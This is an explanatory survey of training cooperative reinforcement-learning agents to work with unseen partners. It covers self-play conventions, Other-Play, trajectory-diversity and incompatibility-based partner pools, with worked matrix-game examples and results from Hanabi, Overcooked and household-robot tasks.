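# Training cooperative agents to play with unseen teammates: trajectory diversity, mixed-ability partners and tasks that arrive over time

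## Why agents trained together fail with new partners

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several software agents, by trial and error, to earn a shared reward. The common method is self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself or with a fixed set of teammates that learn alongside it. Teams trained this way often become very good, but they also often fail when a stranger replaces one member, whether the stranger is a person or an agent from another training run. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of training an agent (the learner) to cooperate with an unseen partner without practice games or further training together.

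A very small game shows the difficulty. Two players each have a left lever and a right lever, and they pull at the same moment without talking. If they pull the same one, the team scores 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Suppose that early in training run A both players happen to pull left slightly more often than right. Pulling left then pays slightly more often, the habit strengthens, and the run ends with two players who always pull left. Run B drifts the other way. Pairing every player with every other gives these scores:

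| | Partner from run A | Partner from run B |
|---|---|---|
| Player from run A | 1 | 0 |
| Player from run B | 0 | 1 |

Both runs found an optimal policy, and more training would change nothing. "Always left" is a convention, an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if all partners share it. Over many runs, half the mixed pairs would agree by chance, for an average of 0.5. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with ten levers, where mixed pairs would average only 0.1.

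### Policies, returns and cross-play

Researchers usually model such games as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of a set of players, a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and probabilities for the next state given the current one and everybody's actions. Each player receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state, and all players receive the same reward. "Decentralised" means that each player must act on its own history of observations and actions. For two players, a few lines of notation suffice:

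- **Policy:** π(a | τ) is the probability that a player takes action a after its own history τ.
- **Return:** J(π, μ) is the expected sum of rewards over an episode when the first player follows π and the second follows μ. Many papers discount later rewards.
- **Self-play score:** SP(π) = J(π, π).
- **Cross-play score:** XP(π, μ) = ½ [J(π, μ) + J(μ, π)], where π and μ come from separate training runs and the average covers both seatings.
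- **Best response:** BR(μ) = arg max over π of J(π, μ), the policy that earns the most with partner μ.

When the two seats have different jobs, each run produces one policy per seat, and π stands for both. To judge a training method, researchers run it several times and fill in a table like the one above. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines the average self-play score as the mean of the diagonal entries and the average cross-play score as the mean of all the others. The gap between these scores measures how heavily the agents rely on private conventions. In the lever game with runs A and B, the gap is 1, the largest possible.

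### Three recurring test games

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, as a benchmark. The team builds five coloured stacks, each from 1 up to 5, for at most 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player may play a card, discard one, or spend a token on a hint, which points out all cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. There are too few tokens to hint at every card, so good teams form conventions about what a player's choice of hint means beyond the colour or rank it points out.

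*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test environment based on the video game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen, where they carry ingredients and dishes, cook soup and serve it. Some layouts have tight corridors where players block each other. Both players see everything in the original environment, but a successor, OvercookedV2, hides some information. In one of its layouts, only one player sees the recipe, and the other must infer it from what their partner carries.

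In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid and collect apples with a "load" action. Agents and apples have numerical levels, and a group can collect an apple only if the agents' combined level is at least the apple's. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with two agents and eight apples, in which both agents must load every apple together. The agents therefore need a shared convention for which apple to go to next.

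### Conventions and narrow experience

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then swapped partners between runs. In a game of laser tag, the agents lost 34.2% of their reward on one small map and 71.7% on a map where they could see less of what mattered. The loss was only 0.3% in an apple-gathering game and 2.2% in a pathfinding game, presumably because those games need little coordination. In Hanabi, Bard and colleagues found that teams mixed from separate runs scored barely above zero. Hu and colleagues later found that a leading method of the time scored 23.97 points in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play, where partners come from separate runs.

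Agents trained together fail with new partners for two reasons. The first is that their conventions clash, as in the lever game. Hu and colleagues describe a Hanabi agent that hints a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner takes the same hint to mean "play your second card".

Agents trained together also fail with new partners because their experience is narrow. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode. Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that self-play agents control which trajectories they train on. As the team improves, its games settle into a routine, and states outside that routine stop appearing in the training data. Training then no longer corrects what the policy would do in those states, but a new partner can reach one with a single unusual move.

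In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025) describe playing informally against published Overcooked agents in the simplest kitchen, where either player can do every step and the main difficulty is staying out of each other's way. When a human put plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion, though they could still perform every remaining step. This failure can be explained without a clash of conventions. The paper gives no failure rate for these games. Some of the agents had been trained with a model of human behaviour, so self-play is not the only training method that can produce brittle habits. Carroll and colleagues measured a similar effect in self-play agents, which did very well when paired with themselves and significantly worse with a model of human play. The pattern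 was similar but weaker with real people.

### The zero-shot protocol and ad hoc teamwork

In its strict form, zero-shot coordination is a protocol in which several designers agree on a training method before they see the game. If they already knew the game, they could simply agree on a move, such as pulling left. Each designer then trains a team alone, sharing no random seeds or trained agents with the others, and keeps one player from it. These players meet for one episode, with no chance to update their policies. Hu and colleagues give the example of car makers whose vehicles must deal with one another in unfamiliar traffic.

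Researchers usually test agents with partners trained by the same program from different random seeds, and rarely with partners built by independent designers. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this shortcut inflates scores. They built 22 variants of one method's code, kept the 11 that learned the game adequately, and measured cross-play, in which separately trained agents play together. The average score was 4.89 when partners came from the same variant and 4.85 when they came from different variants, so sharing code made little difference for this method in this game.

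Ad hoc teamwork is the wider problem of working with teammates that an agent does not control and has not trained with. These teammates may be of any kind, and the agent may be allowed to study them first. Bard and colleagues, for example, suggest giving it ten recorded games of its future partners. The strict zero-shot protocol allows no such study, but it makes the problem easier by assuming that the partner was trained by the same method.

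That assumption can change which choice is best. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. Matching on any of nine levers gives a reward of 1, and matching on the tenth gives 0.9. Partners trained by self-play will each have settled on one of the nine, so an ad hoc agent can do no better than pick among the nine at random, for an average score of about 0.11. Two designers who both plan for strangers will choose the tenth lever because it stands out, and score 0.9. Human partners haven't agreed to any method, so much of the literature uses "zero-shot coordination" more loosely, to mean cooperation with any unseen partner without practice.

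### Other-Play and the label-free problem

Hu and colleagues turned the reasoning about the odd lever into a training method, Other-Play. A one-round game from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, makes it easy to follow. Both players choose one of three actions at once and share the payoff:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
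|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Play 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Play 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play learns either "always 1" or "always 2". Each policy earns 2 when paired with itself and −2 when paired with the other. Swapping the names of actions 1 and 2 is a symmetry of the game because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. Other-Play draws a random symmetry φ in every training episode and applies it to the partner's copy of the policy. The learner maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all symmetries. "Always 1" is now paired with itself half the time and with "always 2" the other half, so it averages 0. The swap doesn't change "always 3", which still earns 1, so Other-Play learns action 3.

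In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of permuting the five colours. Hu and colleagues used Other-Play to raise cross-play scores from 2.52 to 15.32, and from 17.65 to 22.07 when the agents had an extra training task of predicting which cards were playable. They then had 20 board-game players each play with two agents, and the players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent.

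Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries before training starts. This is easy to write for card colours, but in most tasks nobody has such a list. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) note in *Expected Return Symmetries* that finding one automatically can be computationally infeasible in large games. They also note that agents can form overly specific conventions even where the game has no symmetries to break. They instead applied the Other-Play idea to learned relabellings that preserve the scores of already trained policies, whether or not these are true symmetries of the game. In Hanabi this gave a cross-play score of 21.64, against 8.61 for the same base method with all 120 colour symmetries supplied and 4.02 for self-play alone.

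Treutlein and colleagues found that agents can still fail with new partners when the game's symmetries are known. They formalised the setting as the label-free coordination problem, in which each designer receives a copy of the same game with randomly renamed states, actions and observations. All designers use the same learning algorithm, and the score is what a mixed team of their agents earns. Other-Play is not always optimal here. In one example, two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds, scoring +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and each sees the other's first pull. They must choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their lever or both switch. Either plan averages 0.5, and Other-Play does not favour either, so one agent may learn to repeat and its new partner to switch. That pair averages −0.5.

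A shared rule for breaking ties repairs this, and Treutlein and colleagues proved that Other-Play with such a rule is optimal for the label-free problem. They concluded that the formal problem must be wrong, because an arbitrary tie-breaking rule is itself a convention settled in advance, which zero-shot coordination was meant to do without. Other-Play has a related weakness. When two agents must pick the same card out of five interchangeable ones, it stops them from always choosing green but gives them no other way to agree. Benintendi and colleagues address this by showing each agent where its partner is directing its attention.

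Forkel and colleagues have since shown that ordinary self-play can do far better in cross-play than earlier results suggested. They raised the entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices random during training, well above the usual range, and after training let the agents take their most probable action. In four-player Hanabi, raising the bonus increased the cross-play score from 0.31 to 24.10 without a list of symmetries, while the self-play score fell only from 24.59 to 24.34. The poor Hanabi scores of earlier years therefore reflect training settings as much as self-play itself. The method did not work as well in Yokai, a newer test game, where the gap between self-play and cross-play scores closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

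### The two-step recipe and what it needs

The usual alternative needs no knowledge of symmetries. Researchers build a partner pool, a set of policies that coordinate in different ways, and train one learner to do well with all of them by maximising the average of J(π, μᵢ) over the partners μ₁, …, μₙ. Lanctot and colleagues trained best responses to mixtures of policies in 2017, and Lupu and colleagues later brought the idea to zero-shot coordination, with an added reward for differences between the partners' trajectories.

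The three-action game shows why training with a pool of partners can work. If one partner always plays action 1 and the other always plays action 2, each of those actions earns the learner 2 with one partner and −2 with the other, an average of 0. Action 3 earns 1 with both, so the learner chooses it. Other-Play reaches the same answer, but here the learner doesn't need to be told that actions 1 and 2 are interchangeable. If both partners had learned to always play action 1, the learner would have copied them, so the method depends on the variety of the pool.

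Training with a varied pool of partners does not always prepare an agent for new ones. If the pool in the ten-lever game has one partner for each lever, the 0.9 lever works with one partner in ten and averages 0.09, while any other lever averages 0.10. The learner therefore passes over the 0.9 lever, the only choice on which strangers could agree. Training with a varied pool finds behaviour that suits many partners at once, where such behaviour exists. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, judge that methods based on partner diversity often fail to produce reliable cooperation with unseen partners. Researchers still use the approach, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines a partner pool with varied kitchens. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) explores a newer approach,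 in which coding agents write the policy as a program.

Estimating the average over the pool also requires simultaneous access, meaning that the learner can play with any partner at any point in training. The same term applies to tasks when a learner trains on several. Lupu and colleagues' method requires even more, because the partners learn at the same time as the learner and one training objective covers them all. Under sequential arrival, partners or tasks come one at a time, and the learner can no longer sample the earlier ones.

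The difference shows up even in the three-action game. Suppose the learner trains first with the "always 1" partner. Its best response is action 1, for a return of 2. When the "always 2" partner replaces the first, the best response becomes action 2, again for a return of 2. If the first partner then came back, the team would score −2. This loss is called forgetting. A learner that remembered the first partner's habits perfectly could switch back, but only if it could tell which partner it was facing before it had to act. Action 3 is the only action that is safe with both partners, but the learner never had a reason to adopt it because it earned less than the best response at every stage of training.

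## Training partners to follow different trajectories

Training each partner from a different random seed does not guarantee a varied pool. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (Szot, Jain et al., 2023) simulated pairs of household robots and found that most partners from different seeds behaved alike. In a table-setting task, for example, these partners always fetched the bowl, so a learner that trained with them never practised with a partner that preferred to fetch the fruit.

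Lupu and colleagues' method, Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi), trains n partners alongside the learner and rewards differences between the partners' trajectories. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) applies the same kind of diversity term to a pool of 16 partners that includes weaker versions saved partway through training.

### The joint loss

Lupu and colleagues write the learner as BR, because its job is to become a common best response to all n partners. Training minimises a single loss:

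L(BR, π₁, …, πₙ) = −[ Σᵢ J(πᵢ, πᵢ) + Σᵢ J(BR, πᵢ) + J(BR, BR) + α · JSDᵧ(π₁, …, πₙ) ]

Because of the minus sign, a lower loss means a higher total inside the brackets. That total has four parts:

- J(πᵢ, πᵢ) is partner i's self-play score, which keeps each partner competent.
- J(BR, πᵢ) is the score when the learner plays with partner i.
- J(BR, BR) is the learner's own self-play score. Under the strict zero-shot protocol, its eventual partner will be a learner from another run of the same method.
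- JSDᵧ measures how much the partners' trajectories differ. The weight α sets how much this counts relative to reward.

*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) uses the same loss but averages J(BR, πᵢ) over both ways of assigning the two policies to the player roles, which matters when the players start in different places.

The J(BR, πᵢ) terms shape the partners as well as the learner, since partner i can raise its term by becoming easier for the learner to play with. Without the diversity term, the total is highest when all n + 1 policies follow one good convention, and the pool is then no better than a single self-play agent.

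### Measuring how far trajectories differ

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average amount of information that one game gives about which of n equally likely partners played it. It ranges from 0, when all the partners behave identically, to log n, when every game is enough to identify the partner. With natural logarithms, the maximum is 0.693 for two partners and 2.08 for eight.

For example, if partner 1 goes left with probability 0.9 at a single decision and partner 2 does so with probability 0.1, their average policy goes left half the time. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37, a little over half the maximum for two partners.

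For whole games, let τ stand for a complete trajectory (earlier it stood for one player's history). The divergence is

JSD = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ | πᵢ) · log [ P(τ | πᵢ) / P̄(τ) ],

where P̄(τ) is the average of P(τ | π₁), …, P(τ | πₙ). This seems to require a model of the environment, because the probability of a trajectory depends on how the world responds to each action. Lupu and colleagues split it into two factors:

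P(τ | πᵢ) = D(τ) · πᵢ(τ)

Here D(τ) is the probability of the starting state multiplied by every transition probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and πᵢ(τ) is the product of the action probabilities πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ). All partners play the same game, so D(τ) is the same for each of them. It appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, and it cancels:

P(τ | πᵢ) / P̄(τ) = πᵢ(τ) / π̄(τ)

For example, an unlikely shuffle of the Hanabi deck makes a trajectory rare for every partner alike, so the shuffle doesn't help identify who was playing.

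The transition probabilities still affect how often each trajectory occurs, through the factor P(τ | πᵢ) in front of the logarithm. Sampling games played by each partner accounts for this, so the program only has to compute how likely each of the n policies was to choose the recorded actions and doesn't need the transition probabilities themselves.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

Measuring whole trajectories has a drawback. One harmless action in a long game can be enough to identify a partner, and the divergence then reaches its maximum although the partners do nothing else differently. Lupu and colleagues therefore added a discount γ between 0 and 1, separate from the usual discount on rewards. It enters through what they call the local action kernel:

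δᵢ(t, τ) = ∏ᵤ πᵢ(aᵤ | sᵤ)^(γ^|t−u|)

The product runs over all steps u of the game. The action at step t has exponent 1, and an action k steps earlier or later has exponent γᵏ. As an exponent approaches 0, it turns any positive probability into a number close to 1, so distant actions stop affecting the product. The full diversity term compares each partner's kernel with the average kernel δ̄ and averages over the T steps of the game:

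JSDᵧ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ | πᵢ) · (1/T) Σₜ log [ δᵢ(t, τ) / δ̄(t, τ) ]

With γ = 1, every action has exponent 1, so the kernel equals πᵢ(τ) at every step and the formula becomes the ordinary divergence over trajectories. With γ = 0, only the action at step t remains (taking 0⁰ as 1), so the formula compares the partners one action at a time. *Heterogeneous Multi-agent Zero-Shot Coordination by Coevolution* (2022) uses a measure similar to the γ = 0 case, adding the divergence between the policies' action probabilities at each game state to the reward.

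Consider two partners in a ten-step game who act identically except at step five, where each picks up one of two equally good onions. Partner 1 takes the left onion with probability 0.99, and partner 2 with probability 0.01. The formula gives:

| γ | Diversity score | Share of the maximum (0.693) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 92% |

At γ = 1, this trivial difference earns almost the maximum score, which gives the partners little incentive to differ in other ways. At γ = 0, they would have to differ on most steps to score as well. Intermediate values help less as the partners' choices become more deterministic. If each partner always takes its own onion, any γ above 0 gives the full 0.693, because zero raised to a positive power is still zero.

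### The matrix game

Lupu and colleagues tested the method in a one-step game in which player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column of a ten-by-ten table. The first five rows and columns show the pattern:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
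| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 |

The diagonal of 1s, with 0.02 on either side, continues down to row 10 and column 10. Ten cells give the full reward: eight on this diagonal and two in column 1. If separate runs settled on one of the ten at random, mixed pairs would average a reward of only about 0.12. Column 1 gives the full reward with two different rows, so a team that uses it can swap in a player from another such team without loss, even if one team uses row 1 and the other row 2.

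With two partners, the loss contains five returns, each at most 1: two from the partners in self-play, two from the learner playing with each partner, and one from the learner playing with itself. The table below gives the total inside the brackets for different pools, assuming the learner responds as well as it can.

| Where the two partners settle | Sum of returns | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
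| Both on the same diagonal cell | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Rows 1 and 2, sharing column 1 | 5 | 0.693 | 5 + 0.693α |
| Neighbouring diagonal cells | 4.02 | 0.693 | 4.02 + 0.693α |
| Diagonal cells further apart | 4 | 0.693 | 4 + 0.693α |

If the partners settle on two neighbouring diagonal cells, such as row 3 with column 3 and row 4 with column 4, a learner that copies one partner earns 1 with it but only 0.02 with the other, or 0 if the cells are further apart. Partners on rows 1 and 2 avoid this loss, because a learner that plays row 1 and column 1 earns 1 with both of them in either seat. These partners also have the highest possible total for every α above 0, because all five returns and the divergence are at their limits.

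Both the common best response and the diversity term are needed to single out this solution. Two copies of any full-reward cell would also score 5 if the diversity term were removed. Diversity alone would not be enough either, because any two different full-reward cells are equally diverse. Together they leave only the column 1 solution, and separate runs reach it even though they share only the training method.

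The experiments matched this analysis. Lupu and colleagues trained 50 pools of two partners with the diversity term, 50 without it, and 50 individual agents. All three groups reached the best possible score in self-play, and the learners with diverse partners got there faster. Only those learners scored as well in cross-play as in self-play. The other two groups scored slightly better than chance in cross-play. They did not differ significantly, which fits the idea that a pool with a common best response collapses into ordinary self-play without the diversity term.

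### Results in Hanabi

In Hanabi, Lupu and colleagues reported these averages:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Individual Other-Play agents | 24.24 | 23.65 |
| Best response to a pool of Other-Play agents | 24.17 | 23.66 |
| Best response to a pool of Other-Play agents, with TrajeDi | 24.22 | 24.09 |

As in the matrix game, an unregularised pool was no better than individual agents. TrajeDi cut the gap between self-play and cross-play from 0.59 points to 0.13, with stated margins of error of at most 0.07 points. The gain is reliable but small, because every row starts from agents trained with Other-Play, which had already dealt with clashing colour conventions. The scores therefore measure what diversity adds when the symmetries are known in advance, not how well it would work alone.

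### Different trajectories, same strategy

The difference between the partners that play rows 1 and 2 doesn't matter to the learner, because it can play column 1 with both. TrajeDi's loss favours this kind of pool because its return terms are highest when one policy suits every partner, and its diversity term is highest when the partners behave differently.

This is useful under the strict zero-shot protocol, because other designers' runs are also likely to find a solution that has many interchangeable versions. It is less useful when the next partner may come from anywhere. A partner that always plays row 5 and column 5 is competent, but the column 1 learner earns nothing with it and never practised with anyone like it.

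*A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) credits Lupu and colleagues with the idea of best-response classes. Two policies belong to the same class if they score about as well with each other as each does in self-play. Rows 1 and 2 with column 1 form one class, and each diagonal cell forms a class of its own. TrajeDi steers the learner towards the largest class, but a learner that must work with any competent partner needs practice with many classes.

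In larger tasks, partners can differ in many more ways that don't affect the score. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe two Overcooked teams that divide the work the same way but walk different routes through the kitchen. A player could move from one team to the other without affecting the score. A measure based on action probabilities still rates the teams as entirely different because it ignores reward. They propose instead to measure how different partners are by how badly they play together.

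*Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman, Fosong and colleagues, 2022) calls the differences between two partners superficial if the same best response is optimal for both. In one of its test games, two players on a five-by-five grid earn a reward by meeting in a corner. The reward is 1 in two opposite corners and 0.75 in the other two. A good pool of training partners would include some heading for each of the four corners. In one pool from a comparison method, several partners went to the same corner by different paths, and none went to some of the other corners. On a grid this size, 70 different shortest paths lead from one corner to the opposite one.

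Rahman and colleagues tested TrajeDi with γ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In the grid game and in Level-Based Foraging, learners trained with any of these pools did significantly worse with unseen partners than learners trained with a pool chosen for incompatibility. The result was reversed in a cooking game when the unseen partners followed hand-written rules, many of which covered only part of the task. Rahman and colleagues concluded that measuring compatibility directly prevents superficial differences more effectively than tuning γ. Their version of TrajeDi gave each partner its own best response and trained the learner afterwards, so they tested the diversity term but not Lupu and colleagues' full joint loss.

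In the formula, γ controls how far the effect of one unusual action spreads through the rest of the game. A low value keeps a brief quirk from earning full credit, but γ does not account for whether a difference matters. For example, two partners might walk from the bottom-left corner of the grid to the top-right, one going right whenever it can and otherwise up, and the other doing the reverse. At γ = 0, they differ on half of their eight steps and score 0.35, although they end up in the same place. In another eight-step game, two partners might choose different recipes in a single step and otherwise act alike in any given situation. At γ = 0, they score only 0.09, even if guessing the wrong recipe would ruin the meal. Raising γ increases the second score, but it also increases the credit for picking up a different onion.

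The same problem arises when researchers use the divergence to describe a finished pool. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* uses it to compare partner pools produced by several methods in Overcooked. One of its measures is the divergence between the two most similar partners in each pool. To confirm that the partners had different conventions, the researchers also looked at what each one did in particular kitchen situations.

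### Rewarding partners that a classifier can tell apart

Szot and colleagues wanted partners that chose different parts of a household task. Their method, Behavior Diversity Play, uses a classifier instead of comparing action probabilities. The classifier is a network that predicts which partner produced a given behavior.

One shared network plays all the partners. At the start of each game, each of the two players draws a number z from 1 to 8, and the network receives this number along with the player's observations. The network learns to behave differently for each number because its training objective combines three things:

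- the team's reward
- log q(z | τ), where q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct number after seeing the sequence of states τ
- the entropy of the action choices, which encourages each partner to keep its behaviour varied

If the classifier can only guess among the eight numbers, log q is log(1/8), or about −2.08, and it rises to 0 if the classifier is certain and correct. The classifier keeps learning from recent games, so the partners gain by behaving in ways it can recognise. In a second stage, Szot and colleagues freeze the partners and train the learner with them. They switch the partner only every several updates, because frequent changes made learning difficult.

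Behavior Diversity Play is closely related to TrajeDi. When all n partners are equally likely, the Jensen-Shannon divergence equals log n minus the uncertainty that remains about the partner's identity after seeing the trajectory. TrajeDi at γ = 1 therefore also rewards partners that an ideal classifier could tell apart. Unlike TrajeDi, Behavior Diversity Play uses only states, so it does not reward different actions that have the same effect. Its classifier can still distinguish two routes across a room, because they pass through different states. In these experiments, however, there was less scope for meaningless differences in route, because a built-in shortest-path planner handled most of the walking and the policies mainly chose what to do next, such as opening the fridge or picking up an apple.

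The tests used two simulated robots in furnished apartments. Each robot had a depth camera and could sense its partner's distance and direction, but not its actions or plans. The learners met eleven unseen partners, three with fixed scripts and eight trained separately, in room layouts that were also new. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs:

| Source of the partner pool | Set table | Tidy house | Prepare groceries |
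|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play from different seeds | 18.0 | 52.7 | 56.0 |
| Partners trained in random pairs | 30.3 | 56.9 | 56.1 |
| Self-play agents plus earlier versions | 37.5 | 34.1 | 30.0 |
| TrajeDi | 32.5 | 63.6 | 53.8 |
| Behavior Diversity Play | 46.4 | 66.7 | 75.9 |

Szot and colleagues also compared each pair's speed with that of a robot working alone. With unseen partners, Behavior Diversity Play improved efficiency by 19%, 32% and 44% on the three tasks, while TrajeDi changed it by −1%, +30% and +17%. The two methods performed almost equally well on the second task, tidying the house, which can be divided between partners in many ways.

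Part of the difference on the other tasks probably comes from the shared network. The TrajeDi learner completed only 43% of the table-setting games with its own training partners, against 75% for Behavior Diversity Play, so it had trouble learning the task itself. To separate the effect of the shared network from that of the classifier, Szot and colleagues removed the classifier and kept the shared network. Success in setting the table stayed high with the training partners, at 77%, but fell from 46% to 23% with unseen ones. The shared network was therefore enough for learning the task, but the classifier helped the learner work with unseen partners. They did not train a shared network with TrajeDi's diversity term, which would have shown whether it is better to measure diversity by states than by actions.

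### What the objective needs

TrajeDi assumes one fixed task, because the transition probabilities cancel only when every partner plays in the same environment. If one partner trained in a narrow kitchen and another in an open one, the walls would make their trajectories differ, and the formula would not separate this effect from differences in behaviour.

It also assumes that roles are interchangeable. The program compares partners by computing how likely each one was to take another's actions, so all of them need the same kinds of observation and the same set of actions. A partner that can chop vegetables is instantly distinguishable from one that cannot, so the pair would get full credit at γ = 1 for a difference in ability, even if both planned their work in the same way. The learner must also be able to take either role to play with itself and with every partner.

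All partners in the pool learn from the same reward, so Powell and colleagues tested learners with unseen partners that had learned from different ones. Overcooked gives a reward only for delivered orders, and designers often add small training rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an ingredient in a pot. Powell and colleagues trained the unseen partners with randomly chosen weights on six such rewards. In three kitchens, a TrajeDi learner scored 20.6, 15.0 and 22.5 with these partners. A group of ten TrajeDi learners that voted on each action scored 67.4, 36.2 and 35.8. When each of the ten had trained with a different set of rewards, spread evenly over the possible range, the group scored 131.4, 58.7 and 69.7. Voting explains a large part of the improvement, but the remaining gain shows that training with one reward had produced too narrow a range of partners, even with a diversity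 term.

Researchers must choose the number of partners, n, before training. The best choice depends on the weight α and on how many distinct strategies the game has, which is usually unknown. In the matrix game, only two rows work with column 1. A third partner can either repeat one of them, for a total of 7 + 0.637α, or move to a diagonal cell, for a total of 6 + 1.099α. The second total is higher once α exceeds about 2.2, so the partner moves and the learner trains with a partner it cannot coordinate with. In general, the diversity score stops rising once all n partners are fully distinguishable, even if their strategies are similar.

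Computing the average kernel δ̄ requires every partner's action probabilities, so each recorded game must be run through all n policy networks. If every partner contributes one game, one update takes n² evaluations, or 256 for a pool of 16. Neither people nor programs that reveal only their moves can supply these probabilities.

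## Training partners that are incompatible with one another

To test whether a difference between two partners matters, researchers can pair each partner with its own best response, then swap the best responses and compare the teams' scores. The difference is superficial if both new pairs still score well, but if their scores fall sharply, the learner has to treat the two partners differently.

*Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) presents LIPO, a training method based on this test. It proves that incompatible policies cannot be similar, so if two good teams score low when their members are mixed, the teams must behave differently. Best-Response Diversity (BRDiv), by Rahman and colleagues, uses the same idea with a different formula.

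### What LIPO and BRDiv push up and down

Suppose that three partners in Rahman and colleagues' corner game are partway through training, and that partners 1 and 2 mostly head for the same corner. Each cell of this invented cross-play matrix gives the average return when the partner in that row plays with the best response in that column:

| | Best response to partner 1 | Best response to partner 2 | Best response to partner 3 |
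|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Partner 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Partner 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

LIPO treats each partner πᵢ as a complete team with one policy per seat, so the teammate it trained with takes the place of the best response. Charakorn and colleagues train all the teams at the same time, and each one maximises

SP(πᵢ) − λ · max over j ≠ i of XP(πᵢ, πⱼ),

where λ sets how much incompatibility counts. The objective raises the diagonal entries and lowers only the largest other entry for each partner. Partners 1 and 2 both have the value 0.9 − 0.8λ, and partner 3 has 0.9 − 0.4λ. The entries of 0.2 play no part until they become the largest.

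BRDiv gives every partner a separate best response and adds up the whole matrix. If Cᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j,

BRDiv = Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ + Σ_{i≠j} (Cᵢᵢ − Cᵢⱼ) + Σ_{i≠j} (Cᵢᵢ − Cⱼᵢ).

The second sum compares each diagonal entry with the rest of its row, and the third compares it with the rest of its column. For K partners, collecting the terms gives (2K − 1) Σᵢ Cᵢᵢ − 2 Σ_{i≠j} Cᵢⱼ. With three partners, each diagonal entry therefore has a weight of 5 and each of the other six entries has a weight of −2. In the matrix above, the diagonal entries sum to 2.7 and the others sum to 2.8, so the score is 5 × 2.7 − 2 × 2.8 = 7.9.

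If partner 2 switches to an unused corner that scores only 0.75, its score with its own best response falls from 0.9 to 0.75. Its scores with the others fall to 0, as do the others' scores with its best response. The BRDiv value rises to 5 × 2.55 − 2 × 0.4 = 11.95. Partner 2's LIPO value changes from 0.9 − 0.8λ to 0.75, an improvement if λ is above about 0.19. Both methods can therefore add to the pool a lower-scoring convention that ordinary self-play would have abandoned.

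In two simple test games, Charakorn and colleagues found that LIPO discovered more distinct solutions than the methods they compared it with, including solutions that earned lower rewards. They also trained eight teams in an Overcooked game with several recipes. The teams had six different preferences. For example, two teams preferred tomato and carrot salad, and another made any dish with a single ingredient. In *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, the same researchers argue that a robust learner needs specialised partners as well as diverse ones.

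Rahman and colleagues compared pools from several methods and found that a pool's BRDiv value correlated strongly with the learner's later returns with hand-written partners (0.77 in the corner game and 0.80 in Level-Based Foraging). The three objects in the foraging game can be collected in six orders, and BRDiv trained partners to follow different ones. BRDiv's heavy weight on the diagonal keeps unskilled partners out of the pool, which probably explains its weaker results in the cooking game.

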